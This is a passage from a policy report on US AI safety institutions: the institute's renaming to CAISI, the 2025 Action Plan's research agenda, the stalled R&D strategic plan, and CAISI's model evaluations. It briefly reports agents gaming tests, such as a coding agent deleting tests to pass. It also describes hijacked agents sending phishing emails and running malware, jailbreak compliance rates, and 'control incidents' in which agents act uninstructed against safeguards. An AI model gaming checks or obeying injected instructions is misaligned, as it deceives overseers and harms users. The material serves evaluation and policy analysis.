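| Fairness | Not a goal (the partner agreement encouraged work on discrimination) | None | None | Dropped |
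| Individual rights | Part of the institute's stated purpose | None | None | Dropped |
| Synthetic content | Not a goal (the network's members pledged research money, and the misuse guidelines covered sexual images) | None | None (another NIST laboratory tests for deepfakes) | Dropped by the centre |
| Wider harm to society | Risks to public safety in general | Only risks to national security | None (another NIST laboratory studies AI's effects) | Dropped by the centre |

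### The case that the core survived

Many people saw the change as mostly cosmetic. In *Commerce Transforms Center for AI Standards and Innovation*, a statement for Americans for Responsible Innovation, Chris MacKenzie welcomed "the continuation of the Institute's core mission under a new name". In *Commerce rebrands its AI Safety Institute* (2025), Nextgov also expected testing and guidance to continue, and to support the administration's light-touch approach to regulation.

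The table supports this view for the technical work. In 2024 the institute published tests of biology, hacking, software development and resistance to attack. In March 2026 the centre was still testing all four and had added chemistry. The TRAINS taskforce had the same member departments as at its founding, and the institute's study of agent hijacking continued under the new name. Although the June remit was narrower than the 2024 vision, it was close to what the institute had been doing.

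The government's own testing survived the renaming, but at least part of its joint research with companies and universities lapsed for a time. NIST didn't relaunch the consortium until 29 May 2026, when it dropped "Safety" from the consortium's name too and described a new emphasis on measurement, innovation and adoption. It also said it was restarting the group on chemical and biological security, so that group must have stopped. According to NIST's *AI Consortium FAQs*, the consortium's activities would "resume in earnest" in August.

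The guidelines also changed focus, with continued guidance on how to measure models but less sign of guidance on what developers should do when the results are bad. The centre's list for the advisory committee included documents on running automated tests, the statistics of test results and monitoring models after release. It did not include NIST AI 800-1, the guide to managing misuse that the institute had revised in January 2025.

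### The case that subjects and independence were lost

The Congressional Research Service's *Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025), published the day after Lutnick's announcement, described an apparent shift in focus from safety to security. An essay in Tech Policy Press criticized this shift, arguing that security is well documented and measurable but may be too narrow, whereas a commitment to safety includes reducing harm broadly and preparing for long-term risks. The essay also accused the administration of ignoring civil society.

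The last four rows of the table support the complaint about subjects. The centre's stated work no longer includes fairness or individual rights. NIST's recruitment page mentions bias only in the sense of "foreign political bias", such as a Chinese model that repeats government positions. That description does not cover an American model that serves some Americans worse than others.

Work on synthetic content and social effects more plausibly moved elsewhere. NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, which is separate from the centre, tests systems that generate text, images, video and deepfakes, and is developing a benchmark for tools that forensic examiners use to detect deepfakes in evidence. Its Assessing Risks and Impacts of AI (ARIA) programme helps organisations judge the good and bad effects of systems they use. One of the relaunched consortium's six groups supports ARIA, and another,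 run with IARPA, studies misinformation and other weaknesses of language models. However, neither the IARPA group's work nor the forensic benchmark is a general study of harm to the public. The group aims to make language models reliable for intelligence analysts, and the benchmark is for investigators.

The loss was mostly in planned research rather than completed work. The institute's main published tests before 2025 didn't measure fairness or effects on rights, so it had no established programme in either area for the renaming to end. But the renaming removed its reason to start one, and the revised partner agreement no longer invited outside researchers to do that work.

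The institute's independence is harder to judge from a list of tasks. It already answered to a political appointee, the Secretary of Commerce. In June 2025, the office testing American models also became responsible for opposing foreign rules on them, and by March 2026 it was promoting their adoption too. Bad results for an American model would make those other jobs harder. This conflict is a good reason for outsiders to check the center's comparisons of American and Chinese models, but it isn't evidence that staff have altered any results.

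Two later events are more direct signs of political or official control. Under the amended consortium agreement, members may make only one approved public statement about the consortium, and NIST asks them to submit opinion articles for clearance. The limit on statements doesn't cover members' own research, but it makes public criticism of the joint work difficult. The other event came before NIST relaunched the consortium. By early May 2026, Collin Burns, a former Anthropic employee, had lost the director's job after four days. According to Axios' *U.S. ramps up frontier AI testing as White House pivots toward safety* (2026), he had reportedly been "pushed out".

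## The research the 2025 AI Action Plan asked for

Seven weeks after Lutnick renamed the institute, the White House gave the new centre a longer list of work in *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a plan for the whole government. Published on 23 July, the plan makes recommendations on innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. According to *Trump's Plan for AI*, a summary by CSET, a Georgetown University research centre, three officials wrote it: Michael Kratsios, the director of OSTP; David Sacks, Trump's special adviser on AI and cryptocurrency; and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also acting as national security adviser.

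Most of the plan's recommendations are about regulation, energy, exports, jobs and getting more people to use AI. Safety research appears mainly under four headings, which fill less than three of the plan's 23 pages. The plan appropriates no money and gives no dollar figure for any of the research. Its only timetable for this work is a request for meetings at least twice a year.

### Interpretability, control and robustness

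The White House began this part by conceding that nobody understands the inner workings of frontier models well. Engineers know in general how a large language model operates, but they often can't explain why it produced a particular output. That makes its behaviour hard to predict, and an unpredictable system is hard to use in defence or anywhere else that lives are at stake. The stated reason for the research is therefore that it would let the government use AI in more high-stakes national security work. The plan recommends three actions:

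- DARPA should lead a technology development programme, with CAISI and NSF, on interpretability, AI control systems and adversarial robustness. This became AI Forge.
- The next National AI R and D Strategic Plan, which OSTP leads, should give priority to fundamental advances in the same three subjects.
- The Defense, Energy and Homeland Security departments, CAISI, NSF and academic partners should organise a hackathon, a short event at which people from American universities would test AI systems. They would look at transparency, effectiveness, "use control" and security flaws.

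The plan doesn't define any of the three subjects. House Science Committee staff interpreted "control" as keeping AI systems under human control, and "robustness" as withstanding attacks from adversaries such as China. DARPA uses "control" more broadly, so an agency could count a lot of ordinary engineering as work on control.

The promise to prioritise this research is also weaker than it looks, because the White House asked under the preceding heading that the same strategic plan also prioritise research that makes AI more capable. It did not rank the two priorities.

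### Evaluation

The White House described evaluations as a way to measure how well and how reliably AI systems perform, especially in regulated industries. It suggested that regulators might eventually use them when they apply existing law. Five actions follow:

- NIST, including CAISI, should publish guidelines and resources that help federal agencies test AI systems for their own purposes and for compliance with the law.
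- NIST, the Energy Department, NSF and other science agencies should support the science of measuring and evaluating models.
- CAISI should host meetings at least twice a year where agencies and researchers share what they have learned about building evaluations.
- The Energy Department and NSF should invest in testbeds, secure real-world settings where researchers can try out AI systems for farming, transport, healthcare and other uses.
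- The Commerce Department should convene NIST's AI Consortium to develop better measurement techniques.

Measurement science is the closest of these to safety research. NIST's *Careers at CAISSI* describes one part of it, in which staff check whether a benchmark measures the ability it is supposed to measure, whether its scores predict anything outside the test, and whether the differences between models are larger than chance would produce. The small samples in the 2024 tests of Sonnet and o1 show why the last check matters. Testbeds are less directly related to safety, because the White House also wanted them to help researchers bring new systems to market.

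### National security risks and biosecurity

The plan warns that the most powerful models may soon add to the risk of cyberattacks and of chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear or explosive weapons. It also argues for testing American models because they are the most advanced, so their dangers are a preview of what foreign adversaries will have a little later.

CAISI is to lead these tests in partnership with the developers, drawing on agencies that know about weapons and hacking. It is also to assess adversaries' AI systems for backdoors, security flaws and foreign influence, a task worded much like Lutnick's instructions of the month before. The White House asked CAISI, the national security agencies and research institutions to keep the tests up to date, and asked several agencies to prioritize hiring leading AI researchers. In the plan's separate section on free speech, it told CAISI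 to study whether Chinese models repeat Communist Party talking points or censor their answers.

The biosecurity part deals mostly with nucleic acid synthesis, which means making DNA and RNA to order. Someone who used AI to design a dangerous virus would still need the physical material, so a supplier that checks its orders and customers might stop an attack whichever model the attacker had used. The plan would require every institution with federal research funding to buy only from suppliers that screen, and would enforce this rather than rely on voluntary assurances. OSTP would also bring government and industry together to create a way for suppliers to share data about suspicious customers. The last action has the same wording as the one on national security tests, and is the only one of the three that involves testing AI.

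### The Risk Management Framework

The plan's free speech section includes an instruction to delete references to misinformation, climate change, and diversity, equity and inclusion from NIST's AI Risk Management Framework. Congress ordered the framework in a 2020 law, and NIST published it in January 2023. The framework sorts an organisation's work on AI risks into four functions (govern, map, measure and manage), so its wording can influence what companies test for.

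How much NIST has to change depends on how it reads the instruction. The executive summary of NIST's *AI Risk Management Framework 1.0* (2023) doesn't use any of the three terms, but it warns that AI can worsen "inequitable or undesirable outcomes" and harm the environment. It also lists fairness, with harmful biases managed, as one of seven characteristics of trustworthy AI. NIST could leave the summary as it is if it deletes only the named terms. If it also removes the ideas behind them, fairness would probably go, and with it a federal prompt to check whether a system makes more mistakes about some groups than others.

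### What the plan left out

Several parts of Biden's policy have no counterpart in the plan. His 2023 order required companies training the most powerful models to report their test results, whereas the plan relies on partnership with developers. His 2024 memorandum gave the AI Safety Institute deadlines for tests, guidance and a report. The plan's only comparable target for CAISI is to hold meetings on evaluation at least twice a year. The institute's misuse guidelines addressed what developers should do when their own tests show that a model is dangerous, but the plan doesn't ask for guidance on this.

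The plan includes no research on discrimination or AI's effects on individual rights. Its mentions of bias refer to ideological bias in models the government buys. Its research on synthetic content is limited to detecting deepfakes in legal evidence.

The national security part mentions misuse and security flaws, but not the possibility that a model might act against its own operators, except where an adversary has planted a backdoor. That possibility could still fall under the introduction's call to monitor "emerging and unforeseen risks", or under research on control. The plan gives interpretability more prominence than it had in the institute's published tests, which measured only how models behaved.

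### CAISI's seventeen taskings

In December 2025 NIST reported that CAISI had "received seventeen taskings" under the plan. It described their general subjects without listing them one by one. The plan names CAISI in 17 recommended actions, which is probably how NIST arrived at the number. Since one of them is the repeated action on national security tests, there are really 16 different tasks. CAISI's part in them varies:

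- It leads or hosts four: testing frontier models for national security risks, assessing adversaries' systems, studying propaganda and censorship in Chinese models, and holding the meetings on evaluation.
- It carries out two as part of NIST: writing evaluation guidelines for agencies, and working with industry on standards for teams that respond to AI incidents.
- It shares eight with other agencies: the DARPA programme, the hackathon, the national security tests (counted twice), recruiting researchers, protecting American developers from hackers and insiders, standards for high-security data centres, and gathering intelligence on foreign frontier projects.
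- It advises on three that other agencies run: a Homeland Security centre for sharing information about threats to AI systems, an intelligence community standard on AI assurance, and the government's playbooks for cyber incidents.

The wording leaves the size of most of these tasks open. CAISI could satisfy the request for meetings with two afternoon meetings a year, and "evaluate frontier AI systems" could mean one model or all of them. This vagueness helps explain why the Institute for Progress's low and high cost estimates were so far apart.

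### Progress by December 2026

As of 27 August 2026, the Wilson Center counted seven of the plan's 103 recommendations as complete, 54 as partly implemented and nine as in progress, and could not verify the other 33. These totals are of little help in judging the quality of the research.

NIST's own claims also need checking against the plan's wording. In slides from March 2026, NIST matched the recommendation on guidelines for agencies with its draft on automated evaluations, NIST AI 800-2, although it said that work was meant to produce guidelines for frontier developers. Agencies can still use the draft. For the recommendation on meetings, NIST cited two public webinars in March and April, which each drew more than 1,000 registrations. This match is weaker because the webinars came from NIST's Information Technology Laboratory, not CAISI, and were mainly meant to tell the public about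 NIST's work.

Research on testing methods has made more progress. In July, NIST announced a service that grades models in selected areas using data exclusive to the platform (Kelley, 2026, *NIST unveils new AI evaluation platform*). On 24 November the centre released NIST's *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026) as a draft for comment. Uplift is how much an AI system improves what people can do. It matters for both productivity and weapons, where a model that answers biology questions well may or may not make a novice more dangerous. NIST (2026) also published a draft catalogue of attacks on AI systems, which has a new focus on agents and is open for comment until 18 December.

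The work on incidents has extended to unintended actions by AI systems, a subject the plan barely mentions. More than 400 people attended a NIST workshop in May. The resulting report, NIST's *Workshop on SI Incident Management* (2026), cites the Action Plan as its origin and covers harm from malfunctions and unintended actions as well as attacks. In October NIST's centre, the NSA and CISA published *Key Practices for Incident Readiness and Response* (2026), which sets out ten voluntary practices for organisations that train or test advanced agents. It defines a "control incident" as an agent taking significant actions that nobody instructed and that compromise its operator's rules or safeguards. The practices include monitoring agents for unexpected activity, shutting it down, and strengthening containment before letting an agent resume work.

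The government has been less open about testing frontier models. The Wilson Center found several published assessments of Chinese models, but no public record of agencies using those assessments when they buy AI or protect infrastructure. The White House finalised a voluntary framework for testing frontier models in August but still had not released it in September, according to CBS News' *White House framework for testing AI models remains hidden* (2026).

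In the table, "none" means that the plan itself gives no deadline or sum. The findings on biosecurity and testbeds date from the August audit.

| Action | Agencies | Deadline or money | Latest public status |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programme on interpretability, control and robustness | DARPA, CAISI, NSF | None (AI Forge later offered $750,000 to $3 million or more per project) | Under way; DARPA announced AI Forge's agenda in June 2026 |
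| Priority in the national research plan | OSTP | None | Unclear; the government asked for comments in April 2025 |
| University hackathon | Defense, Energy, Homeland Security, CAISI, NSF | None | Unclear; the Wilson Center does not mention it |
| Evaluation guidelines for agencies | NIST, CAISI | None | Partial; several drafts and reports on testing methods |
| Measurement science | NIST, Energy, NSF | None | Under way; new testing platform and research on agents |
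| Meetings on evaluation | CAISI | At least twice a year | Partial; NIST cites public webinars |
| Testbeds | Energy, NSF | None | Partial; NSF has funded some for farming, transport, disaster response and wireless systems |
| AI Consortium | Commerce, NIST | None | Done; NIST relaunched it in May 2026 |
| National security tests of frontier models | CAISI with other agencies | None | Under way through voluntary agreements |
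| Assessments of adversaries' models | CAISI with security agencies | None | Under way; reports on several Chinese models |
| Recruiting AI researchers | NIST, CAISI, Energy, Defense, intelligence agencies | None | Stalled at CAISSI; no team was hiring on 30 September 2026 |
| Compulsory screening of DNA orders | None named | None | No new government-wide rule with enforcement |
| Data sharing between DNA suppliers | OSTP | None | No public sign of a system |
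| Revising the Risk Management Framework | NIST | None | In progress; no revised text by summer 2026 |
| Standards for responding to AI incidents | NIST, CAISI | None | Partial; workshop report and voluntary practices |
| Standards for high-security data centres | Defense, intelligence agencies, National Security Council, NIST | None | Partial; a NIST draft on threats and security gaps |
| Benchmark for deepfake detection | NIST | None | In progress; NIST planned a first release for September 2026 |

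### Reactions

Several policy institutes that worry about advanced AI welcomed the plan's safety content. Researchers at the Institute for AI Policy and Strategy, a think tank, called it "a very promising start" but also discussed its gaps. The Institute for Law & AI thought all three interpretability actions were likely to make frontier AI more secure. It also approved of the plan's attention to weapons and CAISI's work with industry on standards.

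Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Seven Key Features of Trump's AI Plan* treated the passage on interpretability, control and robustness as central to the plan and described it as a call for major investment. That description overstates the passage, because the White House never said how much anyone should invest. The group also saw a growing bipartisan consensus behind many of the plan's provisions, but feared that others, such as limiting funds for states with "onerous" AI laws, would divide the parties.

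In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a critic at the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, thought the White House's plan overlooked several serious risks where the government might need to do more. The first was that even developers don't fully understand how their models work. The White House had made the same point in the plan and recommended three actions in response, so the plan did not ignore the problem. The criticism is stronger if it is about the scale of the response. According to the Wilson Center, Kratsios reduced the plan to three priorities when he explained it to Congress in January 2026. They were removing barriers to innovation, securing energy and exporting American technology, and did not include safety research.

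Others doubted that the agencies could do the work. The Federation of American Scientists' *A National AI Laboratory to Support the Administration's AI Agenda* warned that the Commerce Department faced "immense institutional challenges", partly because federal hiring rules make it difficult to recruit technical experts quickly and keep them. The White House had anticipated some of this and made recruitment a priority. But in September 2026, NIST listed all six of the centre's teams as not hiring, on the same page that called the seventeen taskings "as important as ever".

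The administration's best response to the complaint about funding was its April 2026 request for $27 million for CAISI. This was nearly double the centre's funding at the time. It was just above the Institute for Progress's lower estimate of what the centre's tasks would cost, but less than a third of its higher estimate.

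## Revising the National AI R and D Strategic Plan

The White House intended to include the AI Action Plan's three safety subjects (interpretability, control and robustness) in the National AI R and D Strategic Plan, the government's general statement of the AI research it wants to support. Officials first issued the strategic plan in 2016 and updated it in 2019 and 2023. They started on a new version in spring 2025, but there was no public sign of it as of early December 2026.

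### Who writes the plan and what force it has

Congress made the plan compulsory in the National AI Initiative Act of 2020, which requires a committee of federal agencies to update it at least every three years (U.S. Code, *Title 15—Commerce and Trade*). The director of OSTP co-chairs the committee with an official from the Commerce Department, NSF or the Energy Department, which rotate annually. The plan must set goals, priorities and metrics for federal AI research, and must cover research on "ethical, legal, environmental, safety, security, bias, and other appropriate societal issues". A new version therefore can't lawfully ignore safety or bias, but the law doesn't specify how much attention either should get.

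Twenty-seven officials wrote the 2023 update, ten of them from NIST and the rest from agencies including NSF, NASA, the National Institutes of Health and the Energy Department. They left regulation to other documents.

The plan provides no money and does not require agencies to fund particular projects. It is supposed to influence them through the budget. The same law tells the committee to propose a coordinated AI budget each year, large enough to meet the plan's goals, and to report each agency's AI spending to Congress. The 2023 update also lists metrics for judging agencies, such as how much they invest in AI research, how many scholarships they award, and how many data sets and testbeds they support. None of these metrics covers safety research or its results, so an agency could do well on all of them without funding safety research.

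### The nine strategies of 2023

The committee kept eight strategies from the 2019 version and added one on international cooperation:

1. Make long-term investments in fundamental and responsible AI research.
2. Develop better ways for people and AI systems to work together.
3. Understand and address the ethical, legal and societal effects of AI.
4. Ensure that AI systems are safe and secure.
5. Develop shared public data sets and environments for training and testing AI.
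6. Measure and evaluate AI systems through standards and benchmarks.
7. Find out what workforce AI research needs.
8. Expand partnerships between the government, companies and universities.
9. Cooperate with other countries on AI research.

Interpretability falls mainly under fundamental research and societal effects. The committee wanted theoretical work on how generative AI works and research on explanations that users can understand.

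### Safety and security in the 2023 update

The strategy on safety and security fills two of the update's 38 pages. The committee defined safety as reducing the chance that a system causes new harm, and security as monitoring the system's integrity. It said a fundamental question is how much testing is enough before deploying a system that behaves unpredictably or that nobody can fully explain. The committee did not answer this question in the update, and the AI Safety Institute's brief tests of Sonnet and o1 the following year did not settle it either.

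To make AI safer, the committee asked for research on:

- **Large models.** Safety methods have to keep working as models and data sets grow. The committee also wanted researchers outside the richest companies to have the tools to examine such models.
- **Formal methods.** These are mathematical techniques for showing that a program stays within set limits. The committee suggested new programming languages, formal verification of AI systems, and ways of combining neural networks with automatically written programs.
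- **Systems made of many parts.** Testers should check each part and then the whole, because parts that are safe separately may interact badly.
- **Interaction between people and machines.** The committee wanted safer ways for the two to work together, but gave no details.
- **Long-term risks.** These include an "existential risk" from artificial general intelligence, and large social or environmental harms that could follow if AI becomes part of everything people do. They also include specification gaming, in which a system meets a numerical target without doing the intended task. For example, a coding agent told to make every test pass might delete the tests.

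The committee's security concerns included attackers who corrupt training data or alter a picture or recording in ways people can't perceive, and model inversion, in which an attacker uses a model's answers to reconstruct private training data. Developers rely on a small number of software tools, so tampering with one could compromise many AI systems. The committee recommended red-teaming and mathematical modelling to find and reduce these weaknesses. It also asked for metrics of "goal alignment", which would presumably show how closely a system's goals match what people want from it.

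The list is broad, but the committee did not rank the subjects or assign them to agencies. An agency could follow the strategy equally well by funding only formal verification or by studying specification gaming. The committee wrote only one short paragraph on the long-term risks, although CAISI staff later found agents cheating on tests in much the way it had described.

### Measurement in the 2023 update

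The committee gave measurement five pages and divided the work into five parts.

The committee wanted standards on 13 subjects, including safety, security, privacy, fairness and record-keeping. Researchers would first have to agree on what words such as "interpretability" mean. The committee also asked for research to make it possible to rate, certify and insure AI systems according to their risks.

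The second part covered benchmarks. Work on standards had grown faster than work on tests, especially tests of whether a system is trustworthy. Testers also relied too heavily on a few measures such as accuracy. An airline that uses AI to predict which parts need maintenance, for example, should care less about how many predictions are right than about how long repairs take and how often its aircraft can fly. The committee proposed that the government check tests designed by independent researchers and keep a catalogue of those it approved.

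Agencies were also to build more testbeds, including secure ones where outside researchers could work with sensitive government data. Agencies could require the AI they buy to meet standards, to get companies involved in writing and adopting them.

The last part was auditing and monitoring systems for technical faults, bias and threats to privacy. The committee said many questions about how to do this were unresolved, and that auditors would need methods that could keep up with the number of systems in use.

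Fairness is a concern throughout the measurement strategy. The committee wanted to include underrepresented communities in the design of tests and to measure the social effects of widely used data sets.

### The request for comments in spring 2025

On 29 April 2025, the government asked the public how to rewrite "the previous administration's" National AI R and D Strategic Plan (Federal Register, 2025). The request came from the coordination office of the Networking and Information Technology Research and Development programme (NITRD), which helps agencies coordinate their computing research. People had a month to reply, ideally in two pages and in ten at most.

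The office asked which AI research the government should favour over the next three to five years, and what new kinds of partnership with companies and universities might help. It was particularly interested in research "that industry is unlikely to address" because it may not pay off commercially. The office cited neural networks and reinforcement learning (training by reward) as evidence that such research can be worth funding, since both came from government-funded work before they had commercial uses.

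The notice gives 12 examples of possible research areas, including new algorithms and hardware, AI for scientific discovery, cybersecurity, robots and education. The closest to safety research are "AI standards, security and reliability" and systems that are robust in changing environments. The notice does not mention safety, interpretability or bias. However, the Action Plan called for interpretability research three months later, so the notice is a poor guide to what a finished plan would have contained.

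The Federal Register reported 350 comments. NITRD's *Comments received in Response To Request for Information* page has 333 of them, after staff removed duplicates and submissions that did not answer the request. Officials also planned to consider the more than 10,000 responses to an earlier request about the Action Plan. The 2023 update had drawn just over 60 responses, most of them about safety and security or about ethical, legal and societal effects.

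### Which safety research would companies neglect?

Two think tanks argued for more safety and security research by applying the government's own test of whether industry would do the work anyway. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025) published its advice in June, after the comment deadline. It estimated that American companies had invested $109.1 billion in AI in 2024, almost 12 times as much as Chinese companies, but expected some kinds of research to remain underfunded. It wanted the new plan to favour foundational research, work that would help the government make and carry out policy, and work that companies have no commercial reason to prioritise or publish.

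The reference to publishing matters because a company has good reason to stop its own model from failing in front of customers but may have little reason to show competitors how it did so. Federal funding could therefore be useful even in subjects that companies already study, if researchers had to share their results.

The Institute for AI Policy and Strategy (IAPS) submitted a response to the request. After the Action Plan came out, IAPS researcher Joe O'Brien welcomed the promise to include interpretability, control and robustness in the new research plan. He also wanted work on reliability and security problems that industry neglects, such as interactions between several AI agents. One company might not solve that problem alone, since the agents may belong to different companies.

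Both organisations treat AI largely as a national security issue, so their advice is weak evidence of what the hundreds of other respondents wanted.

The same test can also count against federal funding. If companies are already spending heavily on making models reliable, a sceptic could argue that public money would do more good in physics or chemistry. This argument is fairly strong against funding improvements to the safeguards on one company's product, but weaker against funding testing methods that every developer could use or research whose findings a company would rather keep private.

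### No new plan by December 2026

The notice called the new document the 2025 plan, but no such plan appeared that year. The legal deadline for an update, three years after the last version, passed in May 2026. The section of the law that sets the deadline includes no penalty for missing it.

NITRD's list of AI publications had no new plan in late June 2026, and its news page had none in late July. The newest announcements on the White House page for OSTP, which run to 29 October, do not include one either. A check in early December also found no sign of publication. OSTP may have a draft that it has not released.

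In the meantime, OSTP has published other strategies, including the White House's *National Security Science and Technology Strategy* (2026) in August 2026, which a different law requires. That document covers military capabilities, homeland defence and competition with other countries, and does not replace a general plan for AI research.

The 2023 update is therefore still the latest version. It stayed in effect when Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI, because officials had issued the update five months before the order and under a separate law. NITRD still listed it in June 2026. But an agency would have little reason to follow a plan that the White House wants to rewrite, especially when the president's budget staff have sent newer instructions.

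### The yearly budget memos

Those instructions come in a memo that the directors of OSTP and the Office of Management and Budget (OMB) send to agencies each year. It lists the research that agencies should favour in their budget requests. Biden's officials used the memo for fiscal year 2024 to ask for work on trustworthy AI. The memo provides no money, and Congress can ignore it. But it probably influences agencies more directly than the strategic plan does, because the OMB director, who signs it, also reviews their budgets.

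Vought and Kratsios (2025) issued their instructions, *Fiscal Year (FY) 2027 Administration Research and Development Budget Priorities*, on 23 September 2025, two months after the Action Plan. The White House (2025) included "the interpretability, controllability, and steerability of AI systems", adversarial robustness, resilience and security among its areas of emphasis in fundamental AI research. It also asked for better methods of evaluating qualities of AI such as reliability and accuracy. In a separate passage on biosecurity, it requested research on screening DNA and other biological products by their function, which might catch a dangerous sequence that doesn't resemble a known one.

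The memo covers all its AI safety research in one paragraph, but that paragraph includes the Action Plan's three subjects as well as evaluation. For a year, the memo served much of the missing plan's purpose.

The next memo, *Ushering in a New Golden Age of American Innovation*, issued on 21 July 2026, was very different. In it, Kratsios and Vought (2026) told agencies to make the Genesis Mission, the programme to speed up science with AI, "a central R&D priority". They wanted AI models built for particular sciences, more scientific data to train them on, and automated laboratories. They did not mention interpretability, adversarial robustness or research on evaluating AI.

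In their memo, Kratsios and Vought wrote that the Genesis Mission would avoid "crowding subfields of AI research where private capital is already abundant". This is the same reasoning as in the 2025 request for comments, but here it favours using AI over studying its weaknesses. They also called for AI systems that form hypotheses, run large experiments and interpret the results in real time. Laboratories would need some assurance that such systems were reliable, but Kratsios and Vought did not ask for research on how to provide it.

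The table compares the two memos with the 2023 update.

| Subject | 2023 update | Memo for fiscal year 2027 | Memo for fiscal year 2028 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Interpretability | Research on how models work and how to explain them | Named | Not named |
| Control | Metrics for goal alignment; specification gaming | "Controllability" and "steerability" | Not named for AI |
| Resistance to attack | Corrupted data, altered inputs, model inversion and software tools | Adversarial robustness, resilience and security | Not named for AI |
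| Evaluation | Standards, benchmarks, testbeds and audits | Better methods of evaluation and measurement | Not named for AI |
| Formal verification of AI | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Long-term and existential risks | Named | Not named | Not named |
| Fairness and societal effects | A separate strategy, and part of the one on measurement | Not named | Not named |
| AI for scientific discovery | Included | A priority for applied AI | The main AI priority |

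The 2026 memo does not forbid safety research or withdraw the Action Plan. An agency could still propose safety research as foundational computer science, which the memo favours, or as work that industry is unlikely to do. Kratsios and Vought also encouraged agencies to draw up "gap maps", which compare the research they fund with the unsolved problems in their fields. An agency could use a gap map to argue for neglected safety work.

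However, agencies don't have to account for safety research in their replies. Those with at least $3 billion for research in fiscal year 2026 had 90 days, until 19 October, to send the White House an action plan covering how they award grants, train scientists and work with industry. Kratsios and Vought told agencies to include their choice of research subjects in their budget requests for fiscal year 2028.

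## What CAISI tested and how

While the White House left the national research plan unfinished, CAISI kept testing models and by May 2026 had completed more than 40 evaluations under its agreements with developers, some on models that were still unreleased, according to NIST's *CAISI Signs Agreements Regarding Frontier AI National Security Testing*. The public has seen little of that work. NIST's list of the centre's updates up to that month includes only two reports on pre-release tests, which covered Sonnet and o1 in 2024. Most of what outsiders know about CAISI's methods comes from its reports on Chinese models, which it began publishing in September 2025.

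### How an evaluation works

CAISI's *Assessment of Z.ai's GLM-5.2* (2026), which covers a model that the Beijing company Z.ai released in June 2026, gives the fullest account of the method. American companies usually keep a model's weights (the numbers it learned in training) on their own computers, so CAISI sends its questions through a cloud service. Most of the Chinese models in these reports are open-weight, meaning that anyone can download them, so CAISI copies the weights from the sharing site Hugging Face and runs them on cloud servers it controls. CAISI warns that the same model might behave differently on the developer's own service, especially in tests of security and safeguards.

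Staff also decide which safeguards to leave on. Training builds some refusals into the model, while filters work outside it. To measure what the American models could do, CAISI used versions without the filters, since a blocked answer would look like a lack of ability. It tested their security with the filters on, to match what the public gets. It tested the Chinese models without added filters throughout, which is how a company running its own copy would probably use them.

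CAISI next chooses tasks, mixing public benchmarks with private ones that models are unlikely to have seen. In PortBench, one of the private benchmarks, a model has to rewrite a working program in another language. Hidden tests then check how much of the new version works.

Most of the harder tasks run the model as an agent, in the same kind of loop that the institute used in 2024. Each agent has a budget measured in tokens, the word fragments that models read and write. Each token the model writes counts as 1, each new token it reads counts as 0.23, and every token it reads, new or repeated, adds 0.02. Suppose an agent writes 200,000 tokens and reads one million new ones, but reads ten million in total because it rereads its own record at each step. It has used 630,000 weighted tokens, which is within the one million allowed for PortBench but over the 500,000 allowed for SWE-bench Verified,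 a set of real software faults to repair.

Staff check for faulty settings by trying to reproduce some of the developer's published scores. They also follow the developer's recommended settings, which can affect results. For example, GLM-5.2's mathematics scores were 5 to 10 percent lower without a prompt that Z.ai had supplied.

Scoring is mostly automatic. A program checks whether repaired software works or whether a hacking agent has found a secret string, and another AI model grades some written answers. In tests of harmful requests, CAISI measures whether the model complied and how much relevant detail it gave, because a model can seem to comply without giving useful information.

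CAISI then compares the scores with those of reference models, usually American ones. It publishes the scores but withholds its private tasks, including the sensitive biology questions. Its biology safeguards test doesn't check whether the answers are correct, so a high score shows that a model is willing to answer, not that it could help anyone make a weapon.

### The first DeepSeek evaluation

On 30 September 2025 CAISI published its first comparison of Chinese and American models. It tested three models from the Chinese company DeepSeek (R1, R1-0528 and V3.1) and four American models (OpenAI's GPT-5, GPT-5-mini and gpt-oss, and Anthropic's Opus 4). According to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks*, CAISI used 19 benchmarks, 13 of which measured performance. It had built some of the private benchmarks with universities and other agencies.

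The best American model beat DeepSeek's best model, V3.1, on almost every benchmark. The table shows percentage scores that CAISI published that December, when it added Kimi K2 Thinking, a model from another Chinese company, Moonshot AI.

| Benchmark | Best American score | DeepSeek V3.1 | Kimi K2 Thinking |
|---|---|---|---|
| CVE-Bench: exploiting known software flaws | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 36.7 | 50.5 |
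| Cybench: hacking competition challenges | 73.5 (GPT-5) | 40.0 | 40.0 |
| SWE-bench Verified: repairing software | 66.7 (Opus 4) | 54.8 | 56.2 |
| GPQA: graduate-level science questions | 86.9 (GPT-5) | 79.3 | 83.8 |
| MMLU-Pro: general knowledge | 90.2 (Opus 4) | 89.0 | 89.3 |
| SMT 2025: school mathematics competition | 91.8 (GPT-5) | 86.2 | 93.1 |

DeepSeek was close to the American models in general knowledge but far behind in hacking. This difference matters for national security because a model's ability to answer questions is a poor predictor of whether it can carry out an attack.

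The security tests produced the largest gaps. In hijacking tests like the AI Safety Institute's, agents running on R1-0528, DeepSeek's most secure model, followed malicious instructions an average of 12 times as often as agents running on American frontier models. In a simulated environment, the hijacked agents sent phishing emails, ran malware and gave away users' login details. The ratio does not show how often either group failed, since failure rates of 12 and 1 percent would produce the same ratio as 60 and 5 percent.

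With one common jailbreaking technique, R1-0528 answered 94 percent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 percent for the American reference models.

CAISI also compared costs. DeepSeek was known for low prices, but a model with a low price per token can still be expensive to use if it needs many more tokens to finish a job. NIST reported that one American model cost 35 percent less on average than DeepSeek's V3.1 for similar performance.

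The last two subjects were propaganda and popularity. DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate or misleading Chinese Communist Party narratives as the American models did. Downloads of DeepSeek models had risen nearly 1,000 percent since January 2025.

### DeepSeek V4 Pro

CAISI tested DeepSeek's next major model, V4 Pro, in April 2026 and published the results on 1 May. This time, staff combined scores from many benchmarks into one measure of ability, using a method from item response theory (CAISI, 2026). Examiners use this theory to estimate both students' ability and each question's difficulty from the same set of answers.

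In CAISI's version, each model has an ability θ and each task has a difficulty δ. The chance that the model solves the task is

p = 1 / (1 + e^−(θ − δ)).

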